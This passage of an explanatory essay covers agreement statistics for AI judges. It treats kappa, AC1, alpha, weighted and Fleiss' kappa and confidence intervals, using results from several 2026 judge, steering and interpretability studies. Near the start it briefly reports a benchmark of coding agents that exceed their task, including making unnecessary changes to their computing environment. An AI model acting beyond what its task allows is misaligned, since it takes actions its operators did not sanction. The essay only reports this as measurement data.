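Changing the data can sometimes fix a misleading kappa. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Its standard loading program always puts the better answer first, so the correct label is "A" for every pair and kappa is 0 even for an excellent judge. Norman and colleagues randomised the order of each pair, and their judges' kappas were between 0.616 and 0.898.

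One result in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents that do more than their task allows, is harder to interpret. Three people labelled 200 agent runs, and the researchers compared their majority labels with the labels from three AI judges. On whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human majority on 98.0% of runs, but kappa was −0.01. With 200 runs, both figures are possible only if the judge and the majority disagreed on four runs and never flagged the same run.

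Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas mostly to the rarity of these violations. That explains why the kappas are low, but the sample still provides no evidence that the judge can find a violation when there is one. The same is true of Gemini-3-Flash, the judge they chose for the benchmark, which had 92.5% agreement and a kappa of −0.01 on this question. They would need a sample with many more violations to test this ability.

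Kappa is more useful than raw agreement in another of their comparisons. On whether the agent had followed its instructions, Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human labelers 72.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 70.5%. Kappa was 0.37 for Gemini and −0.03 for DeepSeek, so only Gemini agreed with the labelers more often than expected by chance.

### Alternatives to kappa

Several statistics avoid the fall from 0.70 to 0.13. The table compares them on the two questions above.

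| | Specificity (common label) | Deception (rare label) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on "yes" | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Agreement on "no" | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Prevalence-adjusted kappa sets chance agreement at 0.50 for any yes/no question, which reduces the formula to 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement. It therefore contains no more information than raw agreement, and neither shows that the judges here rarely flag the same descriptions for deception.

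The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 with a different estimate of chance agreement. He assumed that raters guess only on some items, and probably guess little when nearly all their labels are the same. For a yes/no question, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" labels. On the specificity question, π is 0.475, so chance agreement is 0.499. On the deception question, π is 0.095, so chance agreement is only 0.172 and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.172) = 0.82.

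A rarer label lowers chance agreement under Gwet's formula but raises it under Cohen's. Gwet's AC1 is reasonable if most of the "no" items are easy and the researcher mainly wants to credit the judges for getting them right. It is a poor measure of whether the judges can find the rare items, since it is higher for the question where they agree on only 20 of the 170 flagged descriptions.

Agreement on "yes" is twice the number of shared "yes" labels divided by the total number of "yes" labels from both judges. This gives 800 / 950 = 0.84 for specificity and 40 / 190 = 0.21 for deception. It is the easiest of the numbers to explain, but it leaves out the 830 descriptions that both judges labeled "no", and it includes some agreement by chance.

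On the deception question, random labelling would have produced an average of 8.4 shared "yes" labels, for a "yes" agreement score of 0.09. The standard correction for chance turns the observed score of 0.21 into (0.21 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.13, which equals kappa. Correcting agreement on "no" gives the same result, and both corrections give kappa in any two-by-two table where kappa is defined. This is a good argument against dropping kappa whenever it is low. The way kappa weighs common labels doesn't explain the 0.13, because agreement on the rare label alone gives the same value after correction.

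Whether an alternative to Cohen's kappa is appropriate depends on the claim it has to support. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied whether judges told to ignore citation formatting also miss real differences in quality. For one test they built 100 pairs in which one answer was only slightly more specific. Two human annotators agreed on 96 of these pairs, and both called the more specific answer better in one. The researchers reported a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.920 and an AC1 of 0.958. They left out Cohen's kappa because it is known to fall sharply when one label dominates. Their figures imply a Cohen's kappa of a little over 0.3.

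AC1 is defensible there because Zhao and colleagues were showing that people seldom saw a clear difference in these pairs, which is a claim about the most common label. AC1 wouldn't support a claim that the annotators could pick out the same exceptions. The annotators agreed on all 100 pairs where the study did depend on a clear difference, so the choice of statistic didn't matter for those pairs.

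### Weighted kappa for scores

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. If judges score descriptions from 0 to 2, a 0 against a 2 counts the same as a 1 against a 2. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily by multiplying each one by a weight, usually the distance between the two scores or the square of that distance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

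Here two judges score 100 descriptions and agree on 70. All 30 disagreements are by one point.

| | Judge B: 0 | Judge B: 1 | Judge B: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Judge A: 1 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Judge A: 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 40 | 35 | 100 |

Unweighted kappa is 0.55. The scores differ by 0.30 points on average and would differ by 0.84 if the same scores were paired at random, so kappa with distance weights is 1 − 0.30 / 0.84 = 0.64. With squared weights, the expected disagreement is 1.20 and kappa is 0.75.

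The judges could also agree on the same 70 descriptions but disagree as much as possible on the other 30. Judge A gives 15 of these a 0 where Judge B gives a 2, and the scores are reversed for the other 15. Unweighted kappa barely changes, at 0.54, but kappa is 0.36 with distance weights and 0.20 with squared weights.

A paper that reports "weighted kappa" without the weights therefore omits important information, since the same labels produced 0.64 or 0.75 in the first case, depending on the weights. Squared weights penalize small differences especially lightly. They make kappa behave almost exactly like a form of the intraclass correlation, the statistic that van der Ben and colleagues used to measure how consistent feature scores were.

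Researchers can also apply weights to choices between two answers by placing a tie halfway between "A is better" and "B is better". Without weights, if a person preferred A, a judge's tie counts as the same disagreement as a preference for B. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tie: a correct tie between equivalent answers, a reasonable tie on a borderline pair, and a tie that misses a real difference. Half weight seems fairer than no weights, but it treats the last two kinds the same.

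### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for panels

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. When several judges label each item, Fleiss' kappa finds the share of judge pairs that agree on each item, then averages those shares over all items. It calculates chance agreement from the whole panel's pooled labels.

Suppose three judges label 100 descriptions. All three answer "yes" for 40 and "no" for another 40. They split two to one on the other 20, ten with a "yes" majority and ten with a "no" majority. Every pair of judges agrees on the unanimous items, and one pair in three agrees on the split ones, so average agreement is (80 × 1 + 20 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.867. Half of all the labels are "yes", so chance agreement is 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.73.

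The 0.73 would be the same whether the dissents were spread across the judges or one judge dissented in all 20 splits. If Judge C is always the dissenter, Judges A and B have a kappa of 1.00 with each other and 0.60 with Judge C. Only the separate kappas for each pair would show this pattern, which matters a great deal if A and B come from the same model family.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It is more flexible than kappa because it accepts any number of raters, missing labels, and different measures of distance for categories, ranks or scores. Missing labels are common with AI judges because some replies don't fit the required format.

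Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha combines all the raters' labels to calculate chance agreement. In the running example, 70% of the two judges' combined labels are "matches", so expected disagreement is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and alpha is 1 − 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.48. This is slightly below Cohen's 0.50 because Cohen's kappa, unlike alpha, allows for each judge's own leniency when calculating chance. Norman and colleagues write that the two measures coincide for two raters and unordered categories, but this is true, or very nearly true, only when the raters use each label at the same rate as each other. Alpha does not solve the prevalence problem either, and it is also 0.13 on the deception question.

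### Sampling error

Kappa computed from a sample of N items is an estimate. When labels are fairly balanced, its standard error is approximately the square root of p_o(1 − p_o)/N, divided by 1 − p_e. For the specificity question, the standard error is 0.0113 / 0.50 = 0.023, so the 95% interval, kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 0.66 to 0.74.

With the same proportions in a sample of 100, the interval is 0.56 to 0.84. Many papers check their judges on samples of about this size, but an interval that wide can't show that one judge is better than another by a few hundredths. Halving its width takes four times as many labels.

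The simple formula treats chance agreement as known exactly, which is less safe when a label is rare. For the deception question, it gives an interval for kappa of 0.01 to 0.26. A fuller formula, which lets chance agreement vary, gives 0.05 to 0.22. On 100 items with the same proportions, the judges would share only two "yes" labels, and the interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.39. The number of items with the rare label matters more than the total number of items.

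The researcher can also bootstrap the interval by drawing a new sample of the same size from the labelled items, with repeats allowed, recalculating kappa, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several items come from the same source, such as five descriptions of one feature, the researcher should draw whole groups at a time, because their results tend to be similar.

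Papers in this literature still rarely report intervals for kappa, but Zhang and Coston do. Their judge sorted 216 responses by the statistical method used in the code and agreed with a researcher on 94.4% of them. Kappa was 0.911, with a 95% interval of 0.862 to 0.955. The simple formula gives 0.862 to 0.960, so it seems adequate when agreement is high and the labels are reasonably mixed.

### Where the verbal bands come from

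Papers often describe kappa values with words such as "moderate" or "substantial". Most of these labels come from a 1977 paper by J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

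Landis and Koch introduced their kappa bands to help discuss an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and said the divisions were arbitrary. They did not base the bands on the consequences of errors or on a study of which kappa values lead to sound conclusions.

The words are convenient but can mislead. The two imaginary judges, each 90% accurate, would have "substantial" agreement when "yes" items are common and only "fair" agreement when they are rare. The interval of 0.56 to 0.84 from 100 items runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect". A threshold is more meaningful if researchers choose it for their task. For example, they might ask what kappa two trained people reach on the same items, and whether the judges' disagreements are large enough to change the conclusion.

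### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues did the largest study of these statistics for AI judges. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. They say the judges came from nine providers, but their list of models includes ten. They set every judge's temperature to 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, and switched off or limited extended reasoning in the models that have it.

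MT-Bench contains 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, with people's preferences as the correct labels. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Kappa here measures agreement between each judge and the benchmark's labels, not between two judges.

The averages in this table come from their figures for individual judges. The last column is the gap that balanced two-way labels would produce.

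| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Gap (points) | Expected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.831 | 0.444 | 38.6 | 16.9 |
| JudgeBench | 0.791 | 0.554 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| RewardBench | 0.912 | 0.810 | 10.2 | 8.8 |

Norman and colleagues call the difference "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench it was between 33.8 and 41.3 points for every judge, including the newest. They conclude that raw agreement substantially overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones.

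The judges' ranking also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the twentieth on JudgeBench. The exact MT-Bench ranks are not very reliable, because all 21 judges fall between 0.376 and 0.511 and sampling error is about ±0.03. The error is probably larger than that, since the comparisons come from only 80 questions. But on JudgeBench, the gap between Llama's kappa of 0.283 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.875 is too large to be sampling error, even with only 350 pairs.

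### How much of the gap is chance?

The gap between raw agreement (p_o) and kappa equals (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e), where p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With two balanced labels, p_e is 0.50 and the gap equals the disagreement rate. A judge that is right 80% of the time then has a kappa of about 0.60, a gap of 20 points, and one that is right 90% of the time has a gap of 10 points.

This accounts for most of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench. The gap is smaller on RewardBench mainly because the judges make fewer mistakes there.

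Norman and colleagues offer a different explanation: balanced labels raise chance agreement, and the gap shrinks from MT-Bench to RewardBench as the labels become less balanced. But when two raters use labels in the same proportions, chance agreement is lowest when the labels are balanced, as the specificity and deception questions illustrate.

Norman and colleagues' explanation is also inconsistent with MT-Bench's numbers. They describe MT-Bench as having three balanced labels (A, B and tie) and put chance agreement at about one third. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would then give a kappa of 0.77, but its kappa is 0.511. Even two balanced labels would give a kappa of 0.70. For kappa to be 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 0.69.

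The mismatch probably arises because the two figures cover different items. When calculating raw agreement, Norman and colleagues leave out every comparison that people called a tie, but their description of kappa suggests that it includes all three labels. If so, a judge that picks a winner where people saw a tie would lower its kappa but not its raw agreement.

This can be tested on Claude Sonnet 4, which had a raw agreement of 0.843, a kappa of 0.440 and an alpha of 0.423. Suppose people called a tie in 22% of comparisons, the judge never did, and raw agreement excludes those ties. The judge then matched people on 0.843 of the remaining 78%, which is 0.658 of all comparisons. If people and the judge both split wins evenly between A and B, chance agreement would be 0.39. Kappa would be (0.658 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.44, and alpha would be 0.42.

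One assumption about ties reproduces both published values. With a tie share of 21% to 22%, it also gives values within about 0.002 of the published kappa and alpha for GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x22B.

On this reading, counting ties lowers Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 0.843 to 0.658, about 18 points, and correcting for chance lowers it another 22 points, to a kappa of 0.44. For the average judge, ties probably account for 17 to 20 points of the 38.6-point drop. This split is reconstructed from summary figures, because the paper doesn't report the raw agreement with ties included, which would settle the question.

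Earlier results on the same benchmark fit this account. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's choices matched those of human experts 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, close to the values for the 2026 judges. The comparison is inexact because Zheng and colleagues also recorded a tie when GPT-4 changed its choice after they swapped the order of the two responses.

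On MT-Bench, with ties included, two people agreed on 63% of comparisons for the first question in a conversation and 67% for the follow-up. The same conversion gives kappas of about 0.45 and 0.5. So the judges in the 2026 study, whose kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511, agreed with people roughly as well as people agreed with one another. "Moderate" is the correct word in Landis and Koch's scheme, but it makes the judges sound worse than they were, because much of their disagreement with people comes from comparisons on which people don't agree either.

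Researchers can attribute the difference between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement only if both cover the same items. Norman and colleagues are still right that researchers should report kappa and that 85% agreement can sound better than it is.

### Judges that repeat themselves and follow the order

Norman and colleagues also measured how well a judge agrees with itself. They ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same comparisons and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. The average was 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, though high values are unsurprising at temperature 0.

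To test for position bias, each judge saw every MT-Bench pair in both orders. A judge with no position preference should choose the first answer half the time, so the bias is the distance from one half. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement, at 0.992, but also the highest position bias, at 0.192, so it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had self-agreement of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. These judges were consistent across runs partly because they responded to the order in the same way each time.

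A judge's family was a poor predictor of this bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias of any judge, at 0.002, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second highest.

A judge with low position bias can still change many individual verdicts when the order of the answers changes. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, almost as often as Qwen 3 8B at 18.9%. But MiniMax's position bias was only 0.020, because its changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Its self-agreement was also lower than Qwen's, at 0.888, so some of those changes were probably ordinary variation between runs. Running each pair in both orders would reveal the changed verdicts in either judge, but MiniMax would also need repeated runs to separate the effect of order from noise.

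The order of the answers often affected verdicts more on harder material. The average share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, and for GPT-4o-mini it was 12.7% and 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, only about 2%. If two judges favour the first answer, their shared preference will raise the kappa between them, unless the researcher runs each pair in both orders and discards the verdicts that change.

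## How far judges from different families agree

Interpretability researchers who have repeated their labelling with models from other developers have reported agreement ranging from barely above chance to more than 0.8. The judges' families explain only part of that range. The question the judges answer usually matters more, as does whether agreement is measured on single labels or on averages over hundreds of them.

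### Seven judges on 186 claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how often interpretability papers use stronger language than their methods support. They gave each of 186 claims from 50 papers two grades from 1 to 3. The "method rung" is the kind of evidence the paper's method can provide: 1 for a correlation, 2 for the effect of an intervention, and 3 for what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The "claim rung" is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim as worded. Suppose researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activity, and write that the model "encodes" the property. The method gets a 1 and the claim gets a 3, a gap of 2.

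Seven models labelled every claim: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3. Joshi and colleagues count four families, but these models come from six developers. Each model received the same claims, papers and codebook. The codebook listed typical methods and phrases for each rung. Before seeing the data, the researchers decided that Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters, had to exceed 0.6 for both rungs.

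| What the judges labelled | Alpha | 95% interval | All seven gave the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method rung | 0.66 | 0.53–0.77 | 69.9% |
| Claim rung | 0.56 | 0.48–0.62 | 34.4% |
| Gap between them | 0.56 | 0.50–0.61 | 41.4% |
| Confidence in the label, 1 to 5 | 0.11 | 0.06–0.16 | 5.9% |

The method rung met the threshold, though its interval extends well below 0.6, and the claim rung missed it. The judges, claims and codebook were the same in every row, so the differences come from the question. Finding a paper's method in the codebook's list is fairly mechanical. It is harder to decide whether "the circuit" means that there is only one circuit or is just the field's usual wording. The judges hardly agreed on the confidence ratings, partly because some models used very little of the scale. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings averaged 4.99 out of 5.

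Family made a visible difference. Of the 21 pairs of judges, the two Claude models agreed most closely on the method rung, the claim rung and the gap, with weighted kappas of 0.83, 0.71 and 0.76. The other 20 pairs averaged about 0.68, 0.52 and 0.55. But this is only one related pair, and some unrelated pairs came close. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.80 on the method rung, and Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large reached 0.68 on the claim rung.

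Some of this agreement probably comes from judges rating claims with similar severity. Gemini and Mistral both tended to rate claims as strong, with average claim rungs of 2.54 and 2.56, while both Claude models averaged 2.22. Two judges with the same tendency will often give the same rating, whether or not they share training data.

The choice of judge also changed the main result. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% under DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% under Mistral Large. Joshi and colleagues report 53.5%, from an earlier session in which Claude Opus 4.5 could search for papers and people oversaw its work. With the fixed prompt that all seven judges received, Opus found a gap in 41.9% of claims. The two procedures gave results 11.6 percentage points apart, a larger difference than the 8.6 points between Opus and GPT-5.2 on the fixed prompt.

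All seven judges worked from claims that Opus had already extracted, so the agreement figures don't reflect any disagreement about which sentences in a paper count as claims.

### When capability matters more than family

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave judges a task with a known answer. The judge reads five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and picks the one that doesn't, called the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. No model writes a description of the feature, so the result doesn't depend on an explainer.

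The researchers ran this test on 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They calculated each judge's accuracy on each feature from 100 trials for the AI judges and 10 to 20 for a person. The table shows how closely those accuracies correlate across the features.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ 32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
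| Llama 3.1 70B | | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| QwQ 32B | | | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | | | | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | | | | 0.84 |

The smaller Llama model correlates least with the larger Llama model. The smaller model was right only 27% of the time on average, so its scores must reflect a lot of guessing. The four stronger judges come from four different developers, and every pair of them has a correlation of at least 0.85.

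When items have a known answer, competent judges mostly agree, whatever their family. If two judges are each right on 95% of items, they must agree on at least 90%. The claim rung had no known answer, which may be one reason the two Claude models stood out there.

These correlations compare scores for whole features, not individual answers. Suppose two judges each find the intruder in 60% of trials for a feature. Their scores match exactly, but if their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other four texts, they pick the same text in only 40% of trials (both are right in 36% and both make the same mistake in 4%). The 0.91 between QwQ and Claude means that they do well or badly on the same features, but they could still give different answers on many of the trials.

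### Why raw percentages are not comparable

Two studies of steering report very different raw agreement between judges.

In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) steered three small models to follow workplace values such as confidentiality. Two judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, labelled each response "complies", "violates" or "unclear" for every relevant value. They agreed on 87.6% of 41,376 labels, with a kappa of 0.544.

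In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered a small Llama model's answers to climate questions towards one of four values, such as social justice. DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4o each compared steered answers with unsteered ones and chose which emphasised a given value more, with ties allowed. The two judges agreed on 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.393.

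The raw figures are 28 percentage points apart, but the kappas differ by only 0.15 because chance agreement also differs. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives chance agreement as p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ), where p_o is raw agreement.

- For the workplace values, it is (0.876 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544) = 0.73.
- For the climate answers, it is (0.592 − 0.393) / (1 − 0.393) = 0.33.

Most of the workplace labels were "complies", while the climate judges spread their choices more evenly over three options. With a chance agreement of 0.73, the climate judges' kappa of 0.393 would have meant a raw agreement of about 84%.

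Similar agreement rates also produced different kappas within Mittal and colleagues' study. When the prompt listed the relevant values, the judges agreed on 87.8% of labels for Mistral 7B's responses (kappa 0.48) and 88.1% for Phi-3.5-mini's (kappa 0.62). Kappa was lower for Mistral 7B because it complied more often, which raised chance agreement to about 0.76, compared with about 0.69 for Phi-3.5-mini.

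The lower kappa for the climate answers reflects real disagreement. When Pan and colleagues also calculated alpha with ties counted as halfway between the two choices, it fell from 0.38 to 0.35. Alpha should have risen if ties were the main reason for the low agreement, so the judges must often have picked opposite answers. When they left ties out, the judges agreed 73.0% of the time.

Without kappa or the label counts, a reader can't correct the agreement rate for chance. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write and grade accounts of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B. Each account covered the text that activates the feature, the words Gemma favours when researchers intervene on the feature, and the connection between the two. GPT-5.6 Sol then regraded the last two parts using the same evidence and rules, but without the original grades.

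The two judges agreed on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions about the favoured words and 80.4% of those about the connection. The paper doesn't give a kappa for either. The 80.4% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.61 if each judge passed half of the connections, but only 0.39 if each passed 80% of them.

The underlying scores are more informative here. The rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.81 for the favoured words and 0.65 for the connection. For the favoured words, a judge marks which of the recorded words fit the account, and a program then weights them by how much the intervention changed each word's score. For the connection, the judge rates its coherence from 1 to 5. As with the claim rungs, the judges agreed less on the question that left more to their opinion.

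### Stable rankings and unstable labels

Pan and colleagues used their judges to compare nine steering methods. A method's score is its win rate against unsteered answers on the intended value, minus its average win rate on the three other values. A method that makes answers more opinionated about everything therefore scores close to zero.

DeepSeek and GPT-4o disagreed on four in ten comparisons but gave the best method similar scores, 15.25 and 15.42 points. The scores are close because each combines 800 comparisons, and disagreements in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

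The two judges agreed less on the rest of the ranking. One method, which steers with directions taken from a classifier, came eighth under DeepSeek with 1.50 points and second under GPT-4o with 8.08. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between the judges' published scores is about 0.51. Pan and colleagues write that the judges agree closely about methods, which is true of the winner and largely true of the paper's main question, whether a geometric correction reduces unwanted effects on other values. Under both judges, the correction helped for three of the four kinds of steering direction.

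Both judges' scores for the other methods may be too close together to rank those methods reliably. Each method's success rate on the intended value comes from 200 comparisons, so the margin of error is up to about 7 points, and most of the lower scores differ by less than that.

The main result also held with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with DeepSeek on only 55.6% of 6,400 comparisons (kappa 0.353). The measured benefit of the correction was 9.5 points with Llama's labels and 8.1 with DeepSeek's.

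Mittal and colleagues' results show that comparisons can be stable even when the judges disagree about the level of compliance. Their main measure is the share of scenarios in which the response complies with every relevant value. For the three unsteered models, this share was 61% to 64% with the Qwen judge and 44% to 47% with the Mistral judge. A scenario has about 4.3 relevant values on average, and a single "violates" or "unclear" label fails it, so a slightly stricter judge fails many more scenarios.

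Despite this, the judges agreed on nine comparisons between the new method and its alternatives. Each difference kept its direction and statistical significance across judges, and none changed in size by more than 3 percentage points. A researcher could therefore report with some confidence which method did better, but not an exact compliance rate, such as a model complying in 61% of scenarios.

When Mittal and colleagues checked other settings of their method, one lost its significant advantage over prompting under the Mistral judge. Another changed from better to worse than prompting, though neither difference was significant. In that case they ran the Mistral judge at higher numerical precision than in their main check, which used a compressed version. A judge's numerical precision can also affect a close result.

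Differences between methods can also make agreement on single labels look better than it is. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 score text from several steering methods. Over all the methods together, alpha was 0.81. For the methods separately, it was:

| Steering method | Alpha |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.83 |
| LoReFT | 0.77 |
| LAT | 0.71 |
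| DiffMean | 0.71 |
| Prompting | 0.65 |
| PCA | 0.54 |
| DPO | 0.33 |

Only one of the seven methods has a higher alpha than the combined figure. An extreme example shows how this can happen. Suppose one method usually works, another usually fails, and two judges label the same 50 outputs from each. Each judge says "yes" to 90% of the good method's outputs and 10% of the bad method's, but chooses which ones at random. Within each method, kappa is 0. Over all 100 outputs, the judges agree 82% of the time and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.64. The combined kappa is above 0 only because both judges say "yes" more often to the good method's outputs.

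Jafari and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that outputs from DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, are harder to score because they express the intended concept more subtly. Alternatively, DPO's outputs may have been more alike in quality, which would leave less variation for the judges to agree on. Some judges were also consistently more lenient than others, but they ranked the methods in much the same order.

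The combined figure is relevant to a researcher who only wants to know which method works best. It is much less useful to someone who relies on individual labels, for example to filter training data or choose ten features for closer study. That person needs to know how well the judges agree within each kind of item.

### The same judge with a reworded prompt

If a judge often changes its answers when a researcher rewords the question, its disagreement with a judge from another family may have little to do with family. Norman and colleagues found that judges were very consistent when given the same prompt again, but rewording the prompt is a harder test of consistency.

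Pan and colleagues tested how a question's wording affects a judge's choice, using 50 pairs of answers, one from steering with their correction and one from steering without it. DeepSeek chose the corrected answer 20 times when asked which placed more emphasis on the intended value, 24 times when asked which expressed it more strongly, and 33 times when asked which prioritised it more. Depending on the wording, a researcher could have reported that the correction lost, roughly tied or won.

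Any two of these wordings led to the same answer on 46% to 60% of the pairs. Pan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and GPT-4o agreed at a similar rate, 59.2%, and conclude that wording affects individual judgements about as much as model family does.

The comparison probably understates the effect of wording, because the two percentages have different levels of chance agreement. DeepSeek and GPT-4o used three labels and would have matched by chance about 33% of the time. The wording test had no ties, which left only two outcomes and put chance agreement between 47% and 50%. The kappas between wordings on these pairs therefore lie somewhere between −0.09 and 0.25, which is little or no agreement beyond chance and below the kappa of 0.393 between the two families.

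These pairs were also unusually difficult to judge. Pan and colleagues balanced the sample so that earlier results favoured each method equally often. The two methods also emphasise the intended value almost equally, because the correction mainly reduces the emphasis on other values. The researchers reshuffled the answers for every wording, so position bias and ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the changes. With only 50 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points.

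A fairer test would use the same items for both comparisons. Suppose Judge A's kappa with itself is 0.45 when the question is reworded, and its kappa with Judge B is 0.40 on the original wording. Changing the family then adds almost no disagreement beyond what rewording causes, and the researcher should improve the question before adding more judges. If Judge A's kappa with itself is 0.85 and its kappa with Judge B is still 0.40, the two judges apply the question differently.

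### Agreement between people

Agreement between people is another useful baseline, because judges may disagree only where people would too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can explain circuits, the groups of components in a model that carry out a task. It used 84 small models built from known programs, so each component had a correct description to compare with the agent's.

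GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the agents' descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower of the two grades. To check these grades, two people graded 68 component descriptions from ten circuits without knowing which agent had written them. They also graded the agents' descriptions of what each circuit does.

The table compares these results with those from the other studies that had two people label the same items. A dash means the study reports no directly comparable figure.

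| Question | Two people | AI judge and people | Two AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this description of a component correct? | Kappa 0.83 | Kappa 0.76 | – |
| Is this description of the circuit's task correct? | Kappa 0.96 | Kappa 0.80 | – |
| Is this account of a feature's role plausible? | Kappa 0.83 | 95.0% and 92.5% | 80.4% |
| Does this response comply with the value? | Kappa 0.25 | Kappa 0.40 and 0.43 | Kappa 0.71 |

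A kappa of 0.40 between families would be poor on the questions about circuits, but on the question about workplace values it would be higher than the kappa between the two people.

That low human figure comes from Mittal and colleagues, whose annotators labelled 248 items. They agreed on 76.6% of them, but about 80% of the labels were "complies", so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. The annotators had a definition of every value, a worked example and seven rules for difficult cases, so vague instructions are not an obvious explanation for the low figure. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.40, so the true figure could be higher, though still low.

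The Qwen and Mistral judges each had a higher kappa with both annotators than the annotators had with each other, though the Mistral judge's kappas, 0.27 and 0.30, were only slightly higher. The two judges had a kappa of 0.71 with each other. These figures could mean that the judges applied the written definitions more consistently than people did, or that they share a reading of those definitions that people don't.

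Human agreement also depends on the question. In Liu and colleagues' study, two researchers reviewed the same 40 features. They agreed on 37 (kappa 0.83) when deciding whether the account of a feature's role was plausible enough to pass. They agreed on only 28 (kappa 0.58) when sorting the features by whether what activates each one and what it promotes have the same meaning, different but connected meanings, or no clear connection.

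The DeepSeek judge's pass decisions matched those of the two researchers 95.0% and 92.5% of the time, but matched GPT-5.6 Sol's only 80.4% of the time. The researchers probably had more clear-cut cases, because Liu and colleagues chose the researchers' 40 features to include low, middling and high scores, while the check with GPT-5.6 Sol covered all the eligible accounts from 250 features. The lower agreement therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was a worse judge than the researchers.

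Comparing an AI judge with only one person can mislead. Jafari and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of one postgraduate student on 50 outputs and found an intraclass correlation of about 0.70. Without a second person's scores, it is hard to tell whether 0.70 is close to the best possible result. Paulo and Belrose had two people look for intruders on 40 features, with three to five trials per feature. The two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. If the researchers had used only one person, they might have concluded that Claude was as good as a human rater or that it was clearly worse, depending on which person they used.

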